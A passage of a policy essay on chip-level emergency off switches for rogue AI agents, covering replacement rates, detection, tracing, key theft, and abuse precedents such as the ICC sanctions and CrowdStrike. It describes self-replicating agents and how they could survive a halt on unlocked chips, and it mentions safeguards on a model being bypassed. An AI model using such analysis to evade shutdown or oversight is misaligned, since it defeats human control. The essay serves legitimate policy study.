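Defenders can make the agent's targets harder to attack instead of stopping the agent, but the WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how this can fail. WannaCry used a flaw in Windows to copy itself from one computer to another, and locked the files it found. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier that protected machines from this way of spreading, but too many machines had not installed it. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries.

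The first wave was stopped partly by luck. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address before doing anything else. He registered the address, and new copies shut themselves down when they got a reply. An AI agent is unlikely to have such a weakness, and if it did, its owner could remove it.

Defenders can use AI as well. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by an estimated six or seven months on hacking tasks, so a software company with access to the best closed model has about half a year to find its own flaws before somebody can look for them with a model at home. This advantage is easily lost if users don't install the fixes, as happened with WannaCry. Old medical devices and factory controllers may never receive a patch. Patching also doesn't protect people from fraudulent phone calls or new diseases.

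Liability works earlier. If owners had to pay for the damage their agents did, careless ones would have a reason to set spending limits, keep important passwords away from the agent and buy insurance. Insurers might require an automatic halt. Courts are only beginning to deal with such cases. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, but OpenAI made those agents and has money to pay. A household with $200,000 could cover only 0.2% of $100 million in damage.

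Liability would also not deter the few attackers whom Bostrom expects to strike no matter what happens to them. It is one of the measures that reduce the number of rogue agents, so that the police and the banks have fewer to deal with.

### Stopping an agent that has spread worldwide

If an agent were running on many machines in many countries, and could do catastrophic harm from any of them, most of these defences would be too slow. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), by RAND's Michael Vermeer, examines three extreme measures that would be left and finds serious problems with all of them.

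The first is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere, which can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. Power grids are vulnerable because their long cables collect the energy. The effect on a small computer that isn't connected to a long cable is much less certain, so the attack might black out hospitals but leave some of the agent's machines intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

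The second defence is to shut down the internet everywhere. Egypt's government disconnected most of the country for five days in 2011, but it only had to give orders to a handful of providers. The global internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks and has no central switch. Their operators would have to act together, and they would lose the communications they needed to coordinate the repair. Copies of the agent would also survive on the machines running them and could resume when the connection came back.

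Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. Besides the "hunter/killer" mentioned earlier, he discusses "digital vermin", simple programs that would spread through networks and use up the computing power the agent needs. Either would be another self-spreading program that its makers might not be able to recall.

RAND has also run an exercise, the "Robot Insurgency", in which players act as senior American officials during a wave of damaging cyberattacks. The players don't know at first that the attacks come from AI agents. Much of their difficulty is working out who is responsible, which matters because the right response to a hostile state would be wrong for an agent that nobody controls. The exercise suggests that officials could spend the first hours, when a halt would be most useful, arguing about whether AI was involved, though it can't show how likely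 such an attack is.

A chip-level halt would be milder than any of these measures. "Only" comes closest to being true when a catastrophic agent has its own weights and runs on too many machines to seize, some of them in places where no friendly police force can go. ITPro quotes Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point on the difficulty of any shutdown at that stage: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." An all-or-nothing halt would avoid the search by stopping every covered chip. But the countries least willing to help seize a machine also have the strongest reasons to use chips without the override, and the agent would need only a few of those chips to keep going.

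## Whether a halt would reach the right machines in time

An emergency halt stops a rogue agent only if the machine's chip contains the override, somebody notices the harm and traces it to particular chips, and the halt takes effect before the damage is done. A determined owner might also disable the override, which is probably beyond most criminals but not beyond a government laboratory.

### How quickly locked chips would replace unlocked ones

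Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power. Sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up a large majority of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If that growth continued and every new AI chip had an override, chips with overrides would provide most of the world's AI computing power within about two years.

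However, an old chip that adds almost nothing to the world's total can still run an agent, so it also matters how long old chips last, and experts disagree. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, puts their useful life at one to three years, partly because heavy use wears them out. SpaceDaily reports that Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years. The same article cites a Meta study with an annual failure rate of 9%, which would leave 69% of chips working after four years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on records from the Titan supercomputer, where 18,688 graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But Goedecke points out that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

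Companies also stop using chips for their biggest models while many of them still work. For recent designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last known use in training one of the ten largest models. After that, the chips can do less demanding work or be sold. A single A100 was enough to run the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself across four machines in Air and colleagues' experiment.

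Gaming cards are spread across many more owners. *Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, by the market analyst Jon Peddie (2026), reports that 12.5 million graphics cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026. Adding Peddie's figures for the previous three quarters gives 47.8 million for the year. That is about a quarter of the 193 million cards he expects to be in use by 2030. This ratio is only a rough guide to how fast people replace their cards, because some new cards go into additional computers and the forecast is unstable. In December 2025, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) forecast only 152 million cards in use by 2029.

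If owners replace a quarter of all capable machines each year and every new machine is locked, 75% of machines are still unlocked after one year. After four years, 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or 32%, are still unlocked, so 68% contain the override.

| Years since locked chips went on sale | Machines with the override | Unlocked machines left out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75 million |
| 2 | 44% | 56 million |
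| 4 | 68% | 32 million |
| 8 | 90% | 10 million |
| 16 | 99% | 1 million |

The calculation assumes that owners destroy their old machines, but many people sell or store them, and some keep using them for many years. In a July survey of users of the games shop Steam, 4.46% still had cards with two gigabytes of memory, including models nearly ten years old, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026). Those cards are too small for a capable agent, but today's 24-gigabyte cards could last as long. Manufacturers can also bring back old designs. Nvidia re-released the RTX 3060 in 2026, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). The card first came out in February 2021, according to Insider Gaming's *Steam’s Most Popular GPU Is Over Four Years Old* (2025). A law that applied only to new designs would therefore not cover newly made cards of older designs.

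The four years also start only when locked chips go on sale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) estimated that on-chip mechanisms would take another two to five years and reported no known significant recent progress towards them. Even if serious work had begun then, coverage would reach 68% between late 2031 and late 2034.

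An agent that can move between machines needs only one without the override to survive a halt. If 68% of all machines have the override and the agent has copies on ten chosen at random, the chance that all ten have it is only 2%. With 99% coverage, the chance is 90% for ten copies but 37% for a hundred. A malicious owner wouldn't choose at random, since he could buy an old card that lacks the override.

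Better software makes those old cards more useful. *Small models, big threats* (2026) analysed more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face and found that the model size needed for a competitive benchmark score had fallen as much as tenfold in a year. It also simulated how much computing power a malicious person would need for various harmful campaigns, and found that many would run easily on consumer hardware. If a dangerous agent needs 48 gigabytes of memory today and 24 next year, every unlocked 24-gigabyte card will then be able to run it. The number of unlocked machines able to run dangerous agents could therefore grow even while locked machines were replacing unlocked ones.

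### What the designers expect

Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the guarantee processor, write that hardware of this kind will probably govern only the AI development that uses the most computing power, because motivated people will always find some chips outside the system. They call restrictions on small-scale computation "practically always largely futile".

Their design could let a chip whose licence had expired fall back on a baseline allowance. One version of this would let any small enough cluster keep running if its connection was too slow for it to join a larger one. A self-hosted agent on a gaming card or a single server might well qualify, and refusing its licence would then not stop it.

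Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards from chip-level restrictions altogether. They accept that small amounts of computing power might turn out to pose a serious threat. But by then it would probably be impractical to recall the cards people already owned, and locking new ones wouldn't hamper malicious users much. They doubt the restrictions would be worthwhile, since the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies either way.

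They are not very worried about small machines, partly because they expect malicious users to lack powerful models. Guarantee processors could keep a model's weights encrypted and allow it to run only on approved chips. That would help a developer keep a model closed, but it would not restrict Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other model whose weights are already public, so the assumption has already failed for self-hosted agents.

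Aarne and Petrie also expect people with more computing power to stay ahead and to use their better models for defence. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that this lead will shrink, because each increase in a model's size brings a smaller improvement than the last. It concludes that limiting total computing power may not stop the best AI abilities from becoming available to everyone. The conclusion rests on a theoretical model and could be wrong if new techniques favour large AI models. If it is right, small machines will become more dangerous but no easier to control.

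Supporters' best reply is that a partial halt could still do a lot of good. If an agent is sending fraudulent messages from 10,000 similar machines and 6,800 of them stop, it can send 68% fewer messages. A halt might also deprive the agent of its best model, because an off switch designed for data centres would first cover the servers that the largest models need. The agent would then have to use a model that fits on a gaming card. Epoch AI warns that the lag of such models, described earlier, may be longer in real use than on benchmarks.

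How much this helps depends on the harm. Fraud and password guessing depend heavily on computing power, but one surviving copy might be enough to switch off a water plant. An agent that spreads can also recover. In Air and colleagues' experiment, the agent spread from one machine to four in 2 hours and 41 minutes, doubling about every 80 minutes. At that rate, losing 68% of its copies would set it back by only two and a quarter hours. Real targets would be harder to break into, so recovery would take longer, and the agent would have only about a third as many machines left to spread to.

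### Noticing a dangerous agent

A chip can't detect whether the agent it is running is attacking somebody. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The chip does the same calculations whether the owner wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Whether the search is malicious depends on what somebody does with the result, which happens outside the chip.

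Aarne and Petrie think a fairly simple detector on the guarantee processor might recognise and block some particularly risky kinds of biological data. To recognise most other kinds of harm, the chip would need information about the outside world. Somebody could provide it, but they point out that whoever did so would gain a great deal of power over what people could run.

Monitoring the machine from outside doesn't solve this problem either. Ansari reports that software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Those results come from cooperating data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the method on people who disguise what they are doing. The method also detects training, whereas a home agent runs a model that somebody has already trained. Even knowing that a computer is running AI doesn't establish whether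 the AI is doing anything wrong.

The first warning is therefore likely to come from a victim, a bank or a security company. A government that did not want to wait for victims might screen all agents for suspicious behaviour, but dangerous agents would be very rare. Suppose 10 out of 10 million agents are dangerous, and a detector catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It would still flag about 10,000 harmless agents, so only about one flagged agent in a thousand would be dangerous. If each one took half an hour to check, investigators would need about 5,000 hours, or a full working day for 625 people.

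The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million for half the flagged agents to be dangerous. A second detector could achieve this if it also had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But the mistakes would probably be related. For example, an agent that a company uses to test its own defences would look like an attacker to both detectors.

False alarms would be a problem inside a single company too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even if alerts are rare for any one chip, they could disrupt work on a cluster of thousands of chips.

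### Tracing the agent to a chip

Suppose a bank notices an attack and records the IP address it came from. Even if that address leads to the right internet subscriber, a family may have several computers behind it, and an office may have hundreds. The bank's records would not identify the chip that ran the model.

For a targeted halt, the issuer would need a registry linking each chip's identity to its current owner. Aarne and Petrie think this is fairly easy for data-centre chips, because a small number of companies own most of them and already keep records for export controls. Inspectors would make random visits to check that the registered owners still had their chips. Ansari considers a registry feasible in the near term and notes that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips as of 2023.

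*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than looking for data centres. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same computing draws less power and gives off less heat, which makes a small site harder to spot. A self-hosted agent might use eight chips, or even one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers a data centre with 100,000 AI chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but expects the search to become quite difficult below 100.

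A registry of gaming cards would be much harder to keep. Shops sell tens of millions of them a year, and owners resell them without telling anybody. Governments could require people to report each sale, as many countries do for cars. But a malicious owner could give a false name or use a stolen card, so the registry would be less accurate for people who had a reason to avoid it.

Chips could also report where they are, using the timed signals described earlier in the discussion of the Chip Security Act. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for this would cost less than $1 million over several years. But Petrie and colleagues say this method can typically determine only which country a chip is in. It could show that a chip had been smuggled from Singapore to China, but not which flat in Shanghai it was in. A server very close to the chip could give a much more precise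 location, though covering every city this way would take far more servers.

These measures would reduce people's privacy. The registry would show who owned every powerful computer, and the issuer would learn from each licence request that a particular machine was in use and roughly where. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could work out its own location and report only that it was in a permitted area, or contact the server anonymously, so that the server couldn't identify which chip to ignore.

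A targeted halt requires the issuer to single out one owner, and anonymity protects owners by preventing that. Some anonymous credentials partly solve this, because whoever runs the system can use a signature made with a credential to revoke it without learning whose it is. But an agent that breaks into a bank doesn't leave its chip's signature behind, so investigators would still have nothing to connect the attack to the credential.

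An all-or-nothing halt requires neither the registry nor the tracing, because the issuer only has to know that a dangerous agent exists somewhere. In the example above, though, stopping the 10 dangerous agents would also stop every harmless agent on a covered chip.

### Acting before the damage is done

The delay in stopping an agent includes the time taken to notice and trace it, as well as the wait for a refused chip's licence to expire. Suppose a bank takes a day to notice an attack and investigators take two more to trace it. With weekly licences, which have three and a half days left on average, the agent runs for six and a half days. With six-hour licences, it runs for three days and three hours. Even shorter licences could save at most another three hours, so speeding up the investigation would then help much more.

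Whether three days is fast enough depends on what the agent is doing. An agent can make a fraudulent payment in seconds. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and an agent could be faster. A halt would come too late to stop either, but it could interrupt a months-long fraud or an agent that needs weeks to spread.

### Multiplying the odds

A halt succeeds only if every condition is met, so its chance of success is the product of their probabilities. If 68% of machines contain the override, the chance of identifying the right machine in time is 50%, and 90% of locks hold, then a halt succeeds 0.68 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 31% of the time.

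The 50% and 90% figures are invented, but the 50% isn't especially pessimistic. It is the chance of noticing the harm, tracing it and acting before the damage is done. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 51%.

Perfect locks would raise the overall result from 31% to only 34%. Perfect coverage would raise it to 45%, and perfect identification to 61%. Identification therefore matters most for a machine chosen at random. The most important factor changes with the kind of owner, as the next table shows. Its values are also invented, except for the coverage figures in the last two rows.

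| Situation | Override present | Identified in time | Lock holds | Halt succeeds | With perfect coverage | With perfect identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious owner | 10% | 50% | 90% | 4.5% | 45% | 9% |
| Absent owner | 68% | 50% | 100% | 34% | 50% | 68% |
| Agent on ten unwitting hosts' machines | 2% | 50% | 100% | 1% | 50% | 2% |

The malicious owner looks for an unlocked machine, so he has only a 10% chance of ending up with a locked one. In his case, coverage matters far more than anything else. The absent owner doesn't choose her computer with a halt in mind or attack the lock, so the main problem is noticing her agent and finding the machine in time. Once somebody has done that, her internet provider could often cut the agent off without using the chip.

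For the agent on ten machines, a halt succeeds only if it stops every copy, so all ten must contain the override. The example assumes an all-or-nothing halt, which removes the need to trace each copy, but somebody still has to recognise the danger and order the halt in time. Coverage is again the main obstacle. If a partial halt is enough, the odds are much better, because about 68% of the copies stop when the order comes in time.

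A halt is also more likely to work against a malicious owner who wants to run the largest open-weight model. Even at four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill eighteen A100s with 80 gigabytes each. To avoid locked chips, the owner would need three old eight-card servers, which cost more than a second-hand gaming card and are easier to trace. If these obstacles raised his chance of using locked chips from 10% to 50%, and the chance of identifying the chips in time from 50% to 70%, the halt would succeed about 32% of the time instead of 4.5%. He could avoid much of that risk by settling for a smaller model.

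## Whether the switch would be abused, stolen or triggered by mistake

An off switch could do harm if somebody misused it, broke into it or triggered it by accident, even if it rarely stopped a rogue agent. Nobody has ever licensed a large share of the world's computers chip by chip, so nobody knows how often such a system would go wrong. The closest evidence comes from companies and governments that could already disable other people's equipment or services remotely.

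### Tractors and solar panels

In the spring of 2022 Russian soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. CNN reported that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and drove some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The combine harvesters wouldn't start there because somebody had locked them remotely. According to Farm Equipment, a trade publication, the dealership locked them. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reports that Väderstad, the Swedish manufacturer of some of the stolen machines, also said the machines had been locked.

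This use of the power is hard to object to, because the people who lost the use of the harvesters had stolen them. The lock also worked when triggered from the other side of the war. However, CNN's account rests on one unnamed contact, who also said that the thieves had found consultants to try to bypass the lock, and they may have succeeded. DW notes that some American farmers use pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to escape its restrictions on repairs, and that critics worry the company could disable a vehicle for any reason.

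Some owners of solar inverters had a similar experience in November 2024, although they had stolen nothing. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind that household appliances use. Inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere, and their screens displayed a message saying the device was not allowed in the owner's country. Deye had given Sol-Ark the exclusive right to sell its inverters in America, and the disabled ones had come through other sellers. Deye blamed an automatic authorisation check. Reuters could not establish how many inverters had stopped.

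The inverters resemble a chip-level override more closely than the harvesters do, because the manufacturer built in a check that worked against paying customers in their own homes. The reason was apparently a sales agreement that most of those customers would never have heard of.

### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court's judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Under Trump's order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider, according to an Associated Press report (Quell 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

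Microsoft disputes this. It told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial but would not explain how Khan had lost access. The court declined to comment.

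Both accounts can be true if Microsoft kept serving the court while one person there lost his account, but they don't establish who disconnected him. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, later told a House of Commons committee that the court had made the decision. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises an article in The Register, reports that Microsoft then apologised and asked for a correction. That request makes it less likely that the court acted alone, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft cut off the account.

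Whoever did it, the American government only had to make other people afraid of being punished for serving Khan. It didn't need access to his account or a court ruling against him.

The same threat led companies to cut other court officials off from far more than email. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, told the European Parliament that companies had blocked or cancelled her Apple, iCloud, Amazon and PayPal accounts overnight and without notice, according to ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele*, an Estonian news report based on one in The Times. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* adds that Amazon's voice assistant stopped answering the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* puts the maximum criminal penalty at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. It warns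 that companies unsure of the limit may overcomply, cutting off more than the sanctions require.

American courts provided a partial check. Eric Iverson, an American lawyer investigating genocide in Sudan for the ICC, won temporary protection from prosecution. But Quell points out that any American colleague wanting the same protection would have to bring a separate case.

Microsoft has also used this kind of power against a government on its own initiative. In 2025 The Guardian reported that Israel's military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft (2025) said its review had found evidence for parts of the report and it was disabling some cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry. People appalled by Khan's disconnection may well have welcomed this one. In both cases the customer depended on a foreign company's judgement,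 and in Israel's case the main check was Microsoft's review of its own policies and contracts.

### An attack and an accident

Attackers can use an operator's remote controls against its customers. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers used a badly configured remote-access system to enter the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service. They used ordinary management commands to make tens of thousands of modems overwrite part of their memory. This cut off customers in Ukraine and across Europe. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines kept turning, but their operator lost its remote connection to them. Some customers were offline for weeks, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

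Viasat needed a way to send maintenance commands to every modem, and hackers used it to disable modems even though it was not built as a kill switch.

The largest of these failures was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Six days later, CrowdStrike said 97% of the affected systems were working again.

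CrowdStrike had a program that tested each file before release, but the program had a bug and approved the faulty file. The company then sent the file to everybody at once instead of trying it on a small group first. A licence issuer could avoid this second mistake fairly easily by sending each change to a few thousand chips before the rest.

### An AI model withdrawn overnight

The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026, mentioned earlier, looks like a direct test of what people lose when AI suddenly stops. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores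 Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's first statement, which complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a product worldwide over something that people could already do at home. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting it that way, and the government lifted the order only after the company trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

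We can learn little from the episode about what users lost. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so hardly anybody could have come to depend on it, and its older models stayed available. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt companies' work overnight. This was a prediction, though it seems likely for a model that companies had used for a year.

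The suspension is better evidence about whether a shutdown can be limited to particular users. The government wanted to exclude some users, but everyone lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which users those were. An issuer that didn't know who owned each chip would have the same problem if a government ordered it to refuse licences to a particular group.

| Case | Who stopped it | What stopped | Number affected | How long | Check beforehand |
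|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol, 2022 | Dealer or manufacturer | Stolen farm machines | Up to 27 | No known unlocking | None known outside the companies |
| Viasat, 2022 | Hackers | Satellite modems | Tens of thousands | Up to several weeks | Network security, which failed |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | CrowdStrike, by mistake | Windows computers | 8.5 million | Hours to over a week | An automated test, which failed |
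| Deye, 2024 | Manufacturer's automatic check | Home solar inverters | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Khan, 2025 | Disputed; followed US sanctions | A work email account | One person | No known restoration | A presidential order |
| Israeli ministry, 2025 | Microsoft | Some cloud and AI services | One customer | No end date given | The company's own review |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic, on a US order | An AI model | All its users | 19 days | A government order |

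These seven cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they are in the table only because they made the news. Nobody reports on the millions of updates that install without trouble or the stolen phones that their owners lock. Some abuses may also be missing because the victims didn't recognise them. Deye's customers knew what had happened because a message appeared on the screen, but an owner whose licence failed to arrive might assume it was a technical fault.

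The cases also involved much less power than a chip-level override would give. Even the CrowdStrike failure affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. None of the companies could have stopped nearly all personal computation, so nobody has seen how a government or a criminal would behave if they could get that power.

### Stealing or destroying the signing key

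Petrie lists three ways to attack the issuer of chip licences: stealing the key that signs them, destroying it, and cutting the connection between the issuer and the chips. A thief with a copy of the key could run chips that the issuer had refused to license, but could not shut down anyone else's chips.

Signing keys do get stolen. In 2023 a hacking group backed by the Chinese government broke into American officials' email using access tokens it had signed with a stolen Microsoft key. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a congressional hearing, the key dated from 2016 and was supposed to be inactive, and the group took tens of thousands of government emails. The State Department noticed the break-in about a month after it began. A government review found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

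Once Microsoft knew about the theft, it could make its systems reject the old key. The matching public key in Petrie's chips is part of the circuitry, so they would keep accepting the thief's licences for as long as they worked. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches, one theft would unlock only a tenth of the chips. This is a good defence against somebody who wants to unlock a large share of the world's chips, but it is less useful against a malicious owner who needs only eight, since he could buy them from the compromised batch. Several keys within each chip, one for each kind of security block, would protect better against him, because a single stolen key would leave most of the chip locked.

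Destroying the key would be worse for everybody else. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. A replacement key would not help, because the old chips would not recognise its signatures. The paper proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. For example, five complete copies might each have a 1% chance a year of being stolen and a separate 1% chance of being destroyed. The chance of all five being destroyed in the same year would then be one in ten billion, but the chance of at least one being stolen that year would be 4.9%.

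Petrie also proposes a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign a licence. If any three of five parties can sign, a thief has to break into three of them. Requiring all five would make theft harder still, but then a single party could stop every chip by losing its part of the key, going offline or refusing to cooperate, and a shutdown would hurt far more people than a theft. If each party were unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, the issuer would be unable to sign 4.9% of the time if all five were required, and about 0.001% of the time if any three were enough.

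### Licences that fail by accident

The connection can be cut without an attacker. On 6 December 2018, a certificate in Ericsson's network software expired because nobody had renewed it. As a result, up to 32 million people in Britain on O2 and the networks that share its equipment lost mobile data for most of a day, and tens of millions of SoftBank customers in Japan lost service for more than four hours. Much like a chip licence, a certificate is a signed file with an end date.

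A licence service can also reject valid licences while it is online. In August 2007 Microsoft's system for detecting pirated copies of Windows began to reject genuine ones after staff mistakenly put unfinished software on some of its servers. The fault affected fewer than 12,000 computers, which lost only some features, but Microsoft took until the next day to fix it completely. Microsoft said the system was designed to treat every copy as genuine if the servers went down. An emergency off switch can't let chips keep running by default when they lose contact with its servers, because a malicious owner could then defeat it by unplugging the network cable.

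The length of the licence largely determines how much damage mistaken refusals would do. Suppose a billion chips each request a new licence when the old one expires, and the issuer wrongly refuses every request for 78 minutes, the time CrowdStrike took to withdraw its faulty update. With weekly licences, about 7.7 million chips would stop, slightly fewer than the number of computers CrowdStrike crashed. With six-hour licences, about 217 million would. Recovery should be easier than it was for CrowdStrike's customers, because a chip could send another request as soon as the issuer had fixed the fault. But if the locked chip were the computer's main processor, it would need to be able to run at a basic level without a licence to send that request.

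A long failure would also create a queue. If weekly licences stopped for a whole week, all billion devices would be waiting, and an issuer built for the normal rate of 1,650 signatures a second would need another seven days to serve them. An issuer with ten times that capacity would need about 17 hours, but it would have to pay for a lot of equipment that it hardly ever used.

### Pressure on the issuer

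Petrie's list covers only outsiders who attack the issuer, but Khan's case suggests that a government may not need to attack it. If an American company issued the licences, lawyers could argue that signing one for a sanctioned judge's computer counted as "technological support". An employee facing 20 years in prison would probably refuse to sign rather than wait for a court to settle the question. The chips of people on an ordinary sanctions list would then stop working, without any new law about AI.

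Khan found another email provider. The owner of a locked chip could not switch issuers, because the key is built in.

An issuer that couldn't connect licences to people would be harder to use in this way, but the Fable 5 order shows the risk of relying on that. Anthropic could not apply the order to only some users, so it applied it to all of them. A government would be less willing to give an order that would stop a billion computers, and an issuer might be more willing to resist it.

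The grounds for refusing a licence might also widen gradually. The sanctions on the ICC began with one prosecutor in February 2025. By the following autumn they had spread to judges, deputy prosecutors and Palestinian organisations, and on 9 October 2026 the US government sanctioned the court itself, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. The legal basis was a declared national emergency, so limiting a power to emergencies gives little protection if its holder decides what counts as one.

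One of the expiring licences issued with those sanctions lets companies keep dealing with the court on matters such as rent, salaries and insurance until 7 April 2027. The State Department has said it may adjust this licence depending on whether the court's member countries make "meaningful progress" on American concerns, so it is using the renewal date to bargain. A chip issuer could use renewal dates to bargain with a country that depended on its signatures.

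However, the US government held back by issuing a separate licence, with no end date, that allows companies to keep providing the court with internet services, business software and cloud storage. Peter Harrell, a Georgetown University scholar quoted by Cybernews, thinks the government did this partly to avoid strengthening Europe's case for replacing American technology. The court had already begun to move from Microsoft Office to German-made software. Fear of losing customers can restrain whoever holds such a power, but only while those customers have alternatives.

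The switch could come to be used for more than emergencies even if nobody has bad intentions. In 2004 the British internet provider BT built a system called Cleanfeed to block images of child abuse. Seven years later a court ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a website that helped people copy films illegally. The judge gave his reasons in public, and many people would agree with him. Blocking the site was a modest request because the system already existed. If every chip needed a licence, somebody could make the same argument for refusing one to an agent that infringes copyright or to an owner who hasn't paid a fine.

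### Powers that companies already have

Supporters of an off switch can reply that people already live with most of these dangers. Microsoft, Apple and Google can each send updates to more than a billion devices, and a malicious or faulty update could stop those devices from working. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, so it could probably disable many of them too. Cloud companies can close accounts in minutes. Supporters can argue that these powers have not led to tyranny, so one more should not be alarming.

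This is a good reply to the claim that an override would create an entirely new danger. A family whose PC installs every update automatically already trusts Microsoft not to disable it. But a chip licence would differ from existing powers in several ways:

| | Software update | Cloud account | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if the company does nothing | The machine keeps running | The account stays open | The machine stops |
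| Whether the owner can avoid it | Yes, by blocking updates or staying offline | Yes, by using another provider or none | Only with a chip that has no override |
| How many companies hold the power | Many | Many | Possibly one |
| What refusal is for | Disabling a machine would be a misuse | Enforcing the company's terms or the law | Stopping the machine is the purpose |

The top row matters most for accidents. Computers would stop working if a licence issuer failed for a month, whereas a month-long failure of Microsoft's update servers would only make them miss some security fixes.

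The last row matters more for abuse. To disable a customer's computer with an update, a company would have to write the harmful code, get staff to approve it and explain itself if somebody found out. A licence issuer would already have a department for considering refusals, with forms, trained staff and probably a list of who to refuse, so an official could ask it to add a name as a routine request.

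The damage from a failure also depends on how many companies share the power. CrowdStrike's mistake affected less than 1% of Windows computers because most people used other security software. Giving each manufacturer or country its own issuer would limit failures in the same way, but it would make a halt slower and less complete.

The override therefore adds the least danger for owners whose computers are always online and up to date, and the most for owners who deliberately keep a machine out of other people's reach. The second group could include a criminal running a rogue agent, but also a journalist protecting her sources or a hospital that keeps its scanners off the internet. The criminal has the strongest reason to look for an old chip without the override, while the journalist and the hospital would be more likely to buy a new chip with it.

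## Whether the holder of the switch can be bound

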